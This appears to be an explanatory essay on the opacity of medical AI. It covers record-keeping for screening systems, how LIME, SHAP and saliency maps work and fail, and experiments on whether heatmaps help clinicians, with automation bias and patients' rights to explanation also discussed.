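If a second run gave 0.20 instead, the model or the preprocessing might have changed without anyone updating the version number, or the saved images might not be the ones the system originally received. To test the last possibility, the hospital could store a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and almost always changes if any part of the file does.

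Kheiron chose its thresholds using groups of women, and even with a complete record, nobody would know what score this woman would have had if the machine had still been running version 1.7. Finding out would mean X-raying her again on the old software, which would be hard to justify.

It is also hard to decide in advance which settings to record. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven, including the machine version, X-ray exposure, compression force and breast thickness. Keeping the whole header is safer than keeping selected items, because the Scottish researchers did not expect the software version to matter.

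### What screening services kept

Approval does not show that a product will work well with a particular hospital's machines. Google's eye-screening system and Mia both had the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European rules. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that the standards for the CE mark and for American clearance focused mainly on accuracy.

British breast-screening services were poorly equipped to keep the kind of record described above. Kelly and colleagues interviewed nine of them, and eight still used paper to guide each case through screening. Staff valued the paper as a check that they sent each woman the right result, but an AI system cannot read or fill in a worksheet. The researchers also called for services to standardise the data they collect, including the labels in image headers.

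Old records had gaps too. Human readers did not normally mark suspicious areas on the digital images. Because records were missing, the researchers could not locate 39 of the 721 cancers that had appeared after a normal screening result.

The national screening software could not automatically store the AI system's results. It also required a reason for every recall, and the AI system did not provide one.

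## Heatmaps and importance scores: explaining one prediction

Suppose the hospital did keep a complete record of the woman's mammogram, and a second run of the software gives the same score of 0.35. Suppose also that the images were hers and the threshold suited the machine. The hospital still can't tell her why the system scored her mammogram higher than another woman's, which is run opacity in the reasons sense.

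The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, in which a second method explains the trained model's output. LIME and SHAP score each input for its importance to one prediction. Saliency maps, which the Covid-19 auditors used, do the same for the pixels of an image. Grote remarks that few papers on medical image recognition lack a saliency map. These explanations are easy to produce, but showing that they describe the model correctly is much harder.

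### LIME: a simple model fitted around one patient

Imagine a kidney alert with only two inputs, whether the patient is dehydrated and whether she takes a certain painkiller. It predicts these risks:

| | No painkiller | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Not dehydrated | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Dehydrated | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The whole rule is visible, so a reader can check any explanation against it. The patient is dehydrated and takes the painkiller, so her predicted risk is 0.80.

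LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. LIME makes altered copies of the patient's record, runs the original model on each copy, and gives the copies most like the patient the greatest weight. It then fits a simple model, often a short weighted sum, to the results. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

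Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) is the weight of that copy. A further penalty keeps g short. The explanation is the list of weights in g.

Here there are only four possible records. If all four count equally, the best weighted sum gives dehydration a weight of 0.30 and the painkiller 0.40. If a record with one change instead counts a quarter as much as the patient's own, and a record with two changes a sixteenth, the weights become 0.42 and 0.52, although neither the patient nor the alert has changed. The second fit is close for this patient, with a risk of 0.78 instead of 0.80, but it gives someone with neither factor an impossible risk of −0.16. LIME's weights therefore depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses, and a doctor who sees only the two weights cannot tell where they stop being valid.

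With text or images, LIME removes words or patches instead. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a program that classified online messages as Christian or atheist with 92.4% accuracy on test data. Removing and restoring individual words with LIME showed that the program relied on a quirk of the dataset that would not help it on other data.

### SHAP: dividing the credit among the inputs

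SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The method introduces the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change it makes to the prediction, and averages each input's credit over every possible order.

| Order | Credit to dehydration | Credit to the painkiller |
|---|---|---|
| Dehydration first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
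| Painkiller first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The credits add up to 0.70, the full rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.80. But dehydration alone raises the risk by 0.10, and the painkiller alone raises it by 0.20. The other 0.40, more than half of the rise, appears only when a dehydrated patient also takes the painkiller, and the method splits it equally between the two factors.

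The credits do not show this interaction. A second alert with risks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80 would have no interaction, yet its credits would also be 0.30 and 0.40. Removing the painkiller from the patient's record would lower her predicted risk to 0.20 in the first alert, but only to 0.40 in the second. A counterfactual explanation, which Grote describes as examining how small changes to the inputs affect the output, would show this difference. But it would still describe only the prediction, and as the asthma rule showed, a change in a model's output need not match what happens to a patient whose treatment changes.

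For n inputs, the credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The 46 inputs of the pneumonia models form about 70 trillion sets, so software usually has to estimate the credits or use a method that relies on the structure of a particular kind of model.

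Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one way of sharing out the credit has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the credits add up to the change in the prediction. But the proof doesn't determine what an "unknown" input should stand for. The example started from a patient with neither factor, whereas SHAP normally starts from the average prediction. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, that average is 0.35, and the same patient's credits are 0.20 for dehydration and 0.25 for the painkiller. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the change from different starting points, so a score means little to a doctor who doesn't know which one was used.

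### How a saliency map is made

An X-ray has too many pixels to test every combination, so the basic saliency map uses calculus. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps for individual images. If S is the network's score for pneumonia and x is the brightness of a pixel, the gradient ∂S/∂x measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate this gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, then colour each pixel by the size of its gradient.

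For a weighted sum such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are the weights, w₁ and w₂. In a deep network, gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input. If a dense white patch has already pushed the score as high as it will go, making the patch slightly whiter barely changes the score, so its gradient is near zero even though erasing it would change the diagnosis. The Covid-19 auditors' maps came from a family of methods called integrated gradients, which deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one.

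Grad-CAM, a common choice in medicine, works on a coarser scale. Near the end of an image network, the picture has become a set of small grids, often 7 by 7, each recording how strongly one learned feature appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to measure that feature's importance, adds the grids together with those weights, and discards negative values. It then enlarges the result and lays it over the X-ray. If the X-ray is 224 pixels wide, each column of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 pixels. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore comes from the enlargement, not from fine detail in the network.

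### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this with networks that recognised photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In the other, they trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

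Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients on the way back through the network and produces sharp, attractive pictures. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird remained visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself.

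The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A doctor who saw a lung outlined on such a map could easily take the outline as evidence that the network had used the lung.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A method that turned a network's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the output of a version of SHAP for neural networks also changes when the weights are randomized. This rules out one serious fault but does not show that its importance scores are right.

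*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test with eight methods on chest X-rays, using 10,675 images for collapsed lung and 14,863 for pneumonia. A method passed if, after all the weights were randomized, its map resembled the original map no more than the maps of two randomly chosen images resembled each other. Five methods failed on collapsed lung and two on pneumonia. The table shows six of the eight, including XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions.

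| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, everyday images | Arun and colleagues, collapsed lung | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

The results for Guided Backprop conflict, perhaps because the two groups judged the maps by different standards. Chest X-rays look much alike, so maps of different patients may also look alike, which would make the second group's standard easier to meet. Whatever the reason, a hospital should not assume that a method's result on one set of images will hold for its own images.

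Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice and compared the two networks' maps for the same X-rays. For collapsed lung, similarity ranged from 0.176 for the least repeatable method to 0.643 for XRAI, where 1 means identical maps. The two networks may have relied on different features, so the differences between maps need not be a fault in the methods. But a doctor could see the heatmap change after a routine retraining even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

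### Does the map mark the disease?

Another approach is to compare heatmaps with areas that radiologists have marked. Arun and colleagues used a score that rises when a map highlights diseased pixels and falls when it highlights others. For comparison, they also scored a network trained to locate the disease, and an average of all the areas marked in earlier patients, used as the same map for every patient.

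| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average, which does not depend on the patient. But XRAI was also one of the two methods that failed the weight test on both diseases.

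In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with human readers. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that the heatmaps did worse and were not yet ready for clinical use. Two radiologists had drawn the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford, and three others marked the images independently as the human benchmark. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains that one measure, the hit rate, was how often the most representative point of a heatmap or human marking fell inside the reference outline.

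Some hits come from anatomy alone, because the heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray. To separate these from real localisation, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the hottest part of each heatmap, then moved it to a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, one of the displaced boxes was right every time by the loosest standard, so a hit there was not evidence of localisation. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, beat the best displaced box on only two to four of the other seven findings in a set of 984 marked areas. On Saporta's images, they beat it on two or three of eight to ten findings, depending on the measure. Radiologists beat displaced copies of their own boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, so the task was achievable.

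These tests measure how well a map agrees with radiologists, not how faithfully it shows what the network used. As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, the chest drain that reveals a collapsed lung can lie mostly outside the marked area. A map that accurately showed the network relying on the drain would therefore score badly, even though the hospital would learn something important from it.

A heatmap can also match the marked area better while reflecting the classifier less faithfully. Qiu built a method, PACE, which multiplies an ordinary heatmap by a second map of whatever looks unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without diagnoses. By the loosest standard, PACE's box overlapped the marked area in 63.6% of cases, compared with 56.9% for Grad-CAM and 52.7% for class activation mapping, although some of this gain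 came from drawing smaller boxes. To measure faithfulness, Qiu covered patches of the X-ray, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and compared the changes with each map. PACE's map matched them worst of the three, which is unsurprising because much of its evidence comes from a network that played no part in the diagnosis.

### Newer networks and newer maps

Recent results vary widely with the task. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The paper describes the maps from its own system as better. That system is a transformer, a newer type of network that computes how much "attention" each part of an image receives. *Explainable active reinforcement deep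 learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reported a mean overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, where 1 is perfect.

Attention maps come from the network's own calculations, but that doesn't guarantee they are faithful. Qiu describes a study that tested vision-language systems by covering patches of medical images. In six of its seven tests, the parts with more attention tended to matter less to the output. Other designs do better on at least one check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer whose maps changed greatly when its developers randomised its weights.

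Many developers still judge a heatmap by whether it looks right. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray system from 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct classifications, so the score does not show how plausible the maps look when the system is wrong. More seriously, Adebayo and colleagues had shown that maps can look plausible even when the network has learned nothing. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, warns that explanations can be unstable and sensitive to how software prepares the images, and advises against treating them as proof that a model is safe.

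### Would a perfect explanation replace the model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong. If an explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. She would rather hospitals used models that people can understand without a separate explanation method.

This is convincing for explanations of a whole model, but less so for explanations of one prediction. For any one patient, the 241-parameter network in the pneumonia example reduces to a weighted sum with only 11 parameters. That sum is exact for that patient, but it doesn't describe the whole network. The Shapley credits of 0.30 and 0.40 are also correct, but they leave out the interaction. An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, but it may mislead a doctor just as badly as a wrong one if nobody mentions what is missing.

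Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and others rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. On this view, a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system, whether or not that understanding leads to better decisions.

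The comparison with science suits some methods better than others. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows roughly when the answer will be too far off. LIME allows a similar check, because anyone can compare the simple model's output with the original's, as with 0.78 and 0.80 in the kidney example. But a map that stays the same when the network's weights are random does not approximate the network at all. Some critics call post hoc explanations "fool's gold", and the description is fair for Guided Backprop in the 2018 tests. Defenders therefore need to show, for each method, that its output tracks the model it is meant to explain.

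### Where the model responds, and to what

Rudin has another objection, which would apply even to a perfectly faithful heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues quote her as saying that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". If the map has a bright spot over the lower left lung, the network may be responding to the cloudiness of pneumonia, to a wire lying across the chest or to the way a particular machine renders that corner. If the map shows only the size of each gradient, it also doesn't show whether the area raised or lowered the score.

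Named inputs reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. If SHAP gives creatinine a high importance score, the model may have responded to a dangerous level or to a worried doctor's decision to order the test.

To find out what a region contributes, someone has to change it and run the model again, as the Covid-19 auditors did when they swapped the letters on two X-rays. Even that did not show whether the detector had responded to a letter's shape, brightness or position.

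A heatmap would leave the same uncertainty about the woman with the score of 0.35. It could mark a patch of her left breast, and the two radiologists who considered the mammogram normal could look at that patch again. They still would not know whether the system had responded to the shape of the tissue, its density or a texture that the X-ray machine's new software had added.

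## Clinicians and patients: does an explanation help the person who receives it?

A heatmap can describe a network accurately and still not help the person who reads it. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment in which hospital clinicians received advice from deliberately biased models, sometimes with heatmaps that revealed the bias. The advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the heatmaps barely helped.

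### Heatmaps from a biased model

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each assessed nine vignettes (written cases) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or removing enough carbon dioxide. The Hospitalist reports that the vignettes gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, considering each diagnosis separately. They saw two vignettes without a model, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone.

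Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but others followed a false rule. One example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* is a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought these heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model.

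The table gives the results from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Sound model, no heatmap | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Each patient required three judgements, so a fall of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. On a ward, a clinician could then give antibiotics to someone whose real problem was heart failure.

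A clinician who noticed the bias and ignored the model would presumably have been right about 73% of the time, the same as without a model. The heatmaps could therefore have raised accuracy with the biased model by up to 11.3 points, but they raised it by only 2.2, a gain that was not statistically significant. They added 1.5 points with the sound model, where clinicians had far less to gain from them.

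Two-thirds of the participants (66.7%) did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' characteristics, so many of them had little reason to check a heatmap for signs of bias.

### What written cases cannot show

Vignettes let researchers give every clinician the same patients and compare the answers with known diagnoses. But these clinicians were answering an online survey and could not re-examine a patient or repeat a test. In practice, they might take more care because a real patient's health was at stake, but they might also have less time. An editorial by Rohan Khera and colleagues, quoted by AuntMinnie, warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

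Participants also saw only six predictions, so they had little chance to learn which models to distrust. A doctor who used the same model for a year might notice that it predicted pneumonia in nearly every elderly patient. Because the researchers built the bias in on purpose, the experiment shows only how clinicians respond to a biased model, not how common such models are.

The participants were younger than average for the profession, with a median age of 34. The researchers also acknowledged that they had studied the clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand the heatmaps better. Radiologists probably would, because they read X-rays all day.

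### A gain among radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, an abnormal spot that may be cancer. Every radiologist received a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also received a heatmap. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lesions found and the share of clear X-rays correctly called clear) was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups took between 10 and 11 seconds per image, so the heatmaps did not slow the radiologists down.

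Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays when they had no heatmaps and on about ten when they did. This is a useful improvement because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

The system itself was wrong about five of the 50 X-rays, judging by its reported accuracy. It missed two of the seven lesions and raised three false alarms.

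| | Score alone | Score with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists followed the system when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled the system when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The radiologists with heatmaps followed the system more often whether it was right or wrong. The difference for wrong predictions may be due to chance, because it depends on only five X-rays. Even so, it counts against the claim that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, which Hatherley and colleagues quote from the paper in their defence of post hoc explanations. The claim is true only of a parallel experiment, in which 48 factory workers at Siemens checked circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without.

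Heatmaps work well for circuit boards because a worker can usually look at the marked spot and see whether a component is missing. A lung lesion is harder to confirm by eye. And if the system has missed a lesion, its heatmap gives the radiologist no reason to look there.

No group of radiologists worked without the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system itself helped them. Alone, the system had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, higher than that of the average radiologist who saw only its score.

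### Where the experiments disagree

A third experiment, with 220 American doctors, compared two kinds of explanation. The doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice and the explanations, and the advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. One group saw a box around the area on which the advice was based, a local explanation. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. The researchers called this a global explanation, although one typical example shows very little of a model's overall rule.

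| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, the boxes helped more than the other explanation. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between the groups may be due to chance. In one case, the patient had a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 doctors who received this diagnosis with a box got it right, but only three of the 23 who received a wrong diagnosis with a box did. Doctors who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was correct.

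None of the three medical experiments showed that an explanation clearly helped doctors reject wrong advice. Their results differ mainly in how much an explanation helped when the advice was right. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the gain in Jabbour's experiment was smaller because participants also saw biased models and trusted the predictions less. The tasks also differed. A radiologist looking for a lesion can inspect the marked spot and decide, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had to combine the X-ray with a patient's symptoms and blood tests.

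The benefit of the heatmaps also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the radiologists in Senoner's experiment kept the same habits while the system's error rate changed, the heatmaps would change the share of correct answers by 9.7(1 − w) − 6.9w percentage points, where w is the share of predictions that are wrong. This measure counts every X-ray equally, unlike balanced accuracy. The gain is 8.0 points when one prediction in ten is wrong, as in the experiment, and falls to zero when about 58% are wrong.

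No hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong so often, but a biased system could be right about nearly all younger patients and wrong about most patients over 80. Heatmaps might then raise a hospital's average accuracy while making diagnoses worse for its oldest patients.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measure of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it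 was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. Its 30% error rate on the later images was also high.

Doctors can be right to defer to a machine. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes part of automation bias to the belief that a system trained on so much data is probably right, and often it is. In Senoner's experiment, the radiologists who saw only a score relied on the system too little, rejecting more than a quarter of its correct predictions. An explanation therefore has to help doctors distinguish right advice from wrong. If it only makes them more trusting, they will reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice.

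Some explanations cannot help a physician tell safe advice from unsafe advice. In the simulation described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians received safe and deliberately unsafe advice about the same patients, with identical explanations in both conditions.

### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

A recent trial of written explanations appears more encouraging. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases from brief descriptions and scans. Some worked alone and others had help from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Radiologists who received its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points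 more accurate than those who received a diagnosis without reasons (0.3 to 14.2).

But asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also changed its diagnoses. They were right in 80% of cases with the reasons and 75% without, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It was not statistically significant in the cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or equally wrong, but that comparison left out the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

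Reviews of the wider literature find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) covers 13 studies of how explanations affect the joint performance of clinicians and AI. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. These counts are crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (June 2026) also reports both positive and negative effects of explanations. It covers 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and the AI itself helped in 76 of them. The evidence therefore supports giving doctors good predictions more strongly than it supports explaining those predictions.

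Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024) covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations to greater trust. Greater trust helps only if the advice is reliable. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and others in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. By contrast, some studies in the 2026 review of performance found that trust fell, as a hospital would want, when incorrect advice came with an explanation.

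### The same heatmap, read by a developer and a nurse

Some of these failures are examples of user-side opacity, which Grote calls data illiteracy. If Jabbour's age-biased model predicted pneumonia for an 82-year-old man and the heatmap highlighted his collarbones and spine, a developer would probably recognise a shortcut at once. A nurse who had never used a heatmap might think that the colours marked disease, or that the system had checked the whole chest.

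To read the map correctly, the nurse has to know that the colours show what influenced the output, notice that they fall on bone, and realise that bone provides little evidence about pneumonia. She then has to discount the prediction and reach her own diagnosis. A mistake at any step could leave her with the model's wrong answer. Jabbour similarly argues that a clinician must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

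Medical knowledge is not always enough to recognize a faulty explanation. Some of Jabbour's participants diagnosed pneumonia when the heatmap highlighted bones, though presumably all of them knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. They may not have known how to apply that knowledge to a heatmap, or they may not have looked at the heatmap closely. The results don't show which, and each problem needs a different remedy.

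Different users also ask for different things. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies, most using interviews or other qualitative methods. Health professionals mainly wanted to know which features mattered for the patient in front of them, and often asked for visual aids such as heatmaps. Clinicians in one study considered a system's certainty and reasoning very important, particularly when its diagnosis conflicted with their own. Oncologists in another wanted to trace how the system had produced its result. Doctors in rural Chinese clinics had so many patients and interruptions that they had little time for decision-support software.

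*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes how radiologists responded to three explanations of a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. The explanation closest to clinical reasoning earned the most trust but took more mental effort, while an abstract display often undermined trust. A simpler explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions, which helped them find local errors, but it didn't explain the final cancer stage. These are the radiologists' own accounts of what helped, which may not match what improves their decisions. Clinicians commonly ask for heatmaps, for example, but Jabbour's participants gained little from them.

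### Training, summaries and forced pauses

Training is the obvious remedy for user-side opacity. A short course could teach clinicians what a heatmap's colours mean and show them examples of shortcuts. The mammography experiment showed that general medical experience is only a partial substitute for such training, and *MDEF-AI* (2026) notes that expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias in routine tasks. It adds that heavy mental load can increase reliance on AI, so clinicians may not apply what they learned during a busy night shift.

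For some equipment, training also has to cover how to produce the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. The operators' recommendations about biopsies were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the software's advice and 69.2% afterwards. An explanation of the software's output would be of little use to an operator if the error came from the scan.

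A summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses is easier to interpret than a heatmap. A note such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" would have told Jabbour's participants what they failed to infer from the heatmaps. Hatherley and colleagues support combining post hoc explanations with this kind of information, including the data used for training and the cases where the system is known to fail. But a summary can only include weaknesses that someone has already discovered, so Jabbour wants researchers to look for biased behaviour before hospitals start using a model.

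Other remedies slow the clinician down. Hatherley and colleagues mention software that makes users wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before it shows the advice. Looking at the case first without recording a judgement does not seem to be enough. In the experiment with 220 doctors, everyone had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, and most still gave a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Recording a judgement first may help more, but it does not guarantee a correct final diagnosis. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists under time pressure abandoned their own correct assessments after seeing wrong AI advice.

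A hospital that records the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision can also count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. The thyroid review recommends keeping these records. The counts would give the hospital evidence about its own staff and patients, which no vignette study can provide.

Hatherley and colleagues also suggest offering several recommendations instead of one, so that users have to think about the alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Some radiologists in their study received a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, these radiologists still chose it in 80.0% of cases. Radiologists who received a single diagnosis followed it in 30.6% of comparable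 cases. The comparison is not exact because the list and the single diagnosis were wrong for different patients, but the list evidently did not make radiologists sceptical of its first entry.

### What a patient can ask for

Patients rely on a clinician to pass on these explanations, and the clinician may not understand the model. What patients need also varies with the decision. For example, if the kidney alert warns about a woman who takes the only painkiller that controls her arthritis, she has to weigh her pain against the risk to her kidneys.

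Even if an importance score puts the painkiller first, the model's output may not predict the effect of changing her treatment, as the asthma rule showed. Her doctor therefore has to rely on medical evidence about the drug. The explanation can suggest which options to discuss, but it is a poor basis for choosing between them.

British law entitles patients to information they can understand before treatment. Ibrahim and Hudson cite *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, in which the UK Supreme Court emphasised dialogue with patients and their understanding of a decision. The case concerned consent in general, not AI. A doctor could probably meet much of this standard without explaining the model's calculations, by telling the patient that software contributed to the advice, how reliable the software is for similar patients and what the alternatives are.

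The problem is worse after something goes wrong. Under the duty of candour, healthcare organisations must tell patients about certain safety incidents, apologise and set out the known facts. Ibrahim and Hudson imagine a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low, so senior doctors see other patients first. Several hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the system relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. The hospital cannot find out why the system gave so little weight to her confusion, and the supplier refuses to disclose how it works.

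Ibrahim and Hudson argue that using a machine learning system in high-risk care is presumptively unethical if it foreseeably prevents clinicians from justifying their decisions to patients. In their view, a meaningful explanation gives the main features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms and the known limits of the system's reliability for patients like the one being treated. It doesn't have to cover every parameter. They would demand much less of software that predicts missed appointments, because its mistakes do little harm.

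One objection is that an opaque system may save more lives than one that people can understand, and that doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements either. Ibrahim and Hudson reply that colleagues can at least question a doctor about a decision. This is a fair point about accountability, but it does not address the harm to a patient who would have survived with the more accurate system. The argument also rests on an invented case, so it is not evidence of how patients would weigh accuracy against explanation.

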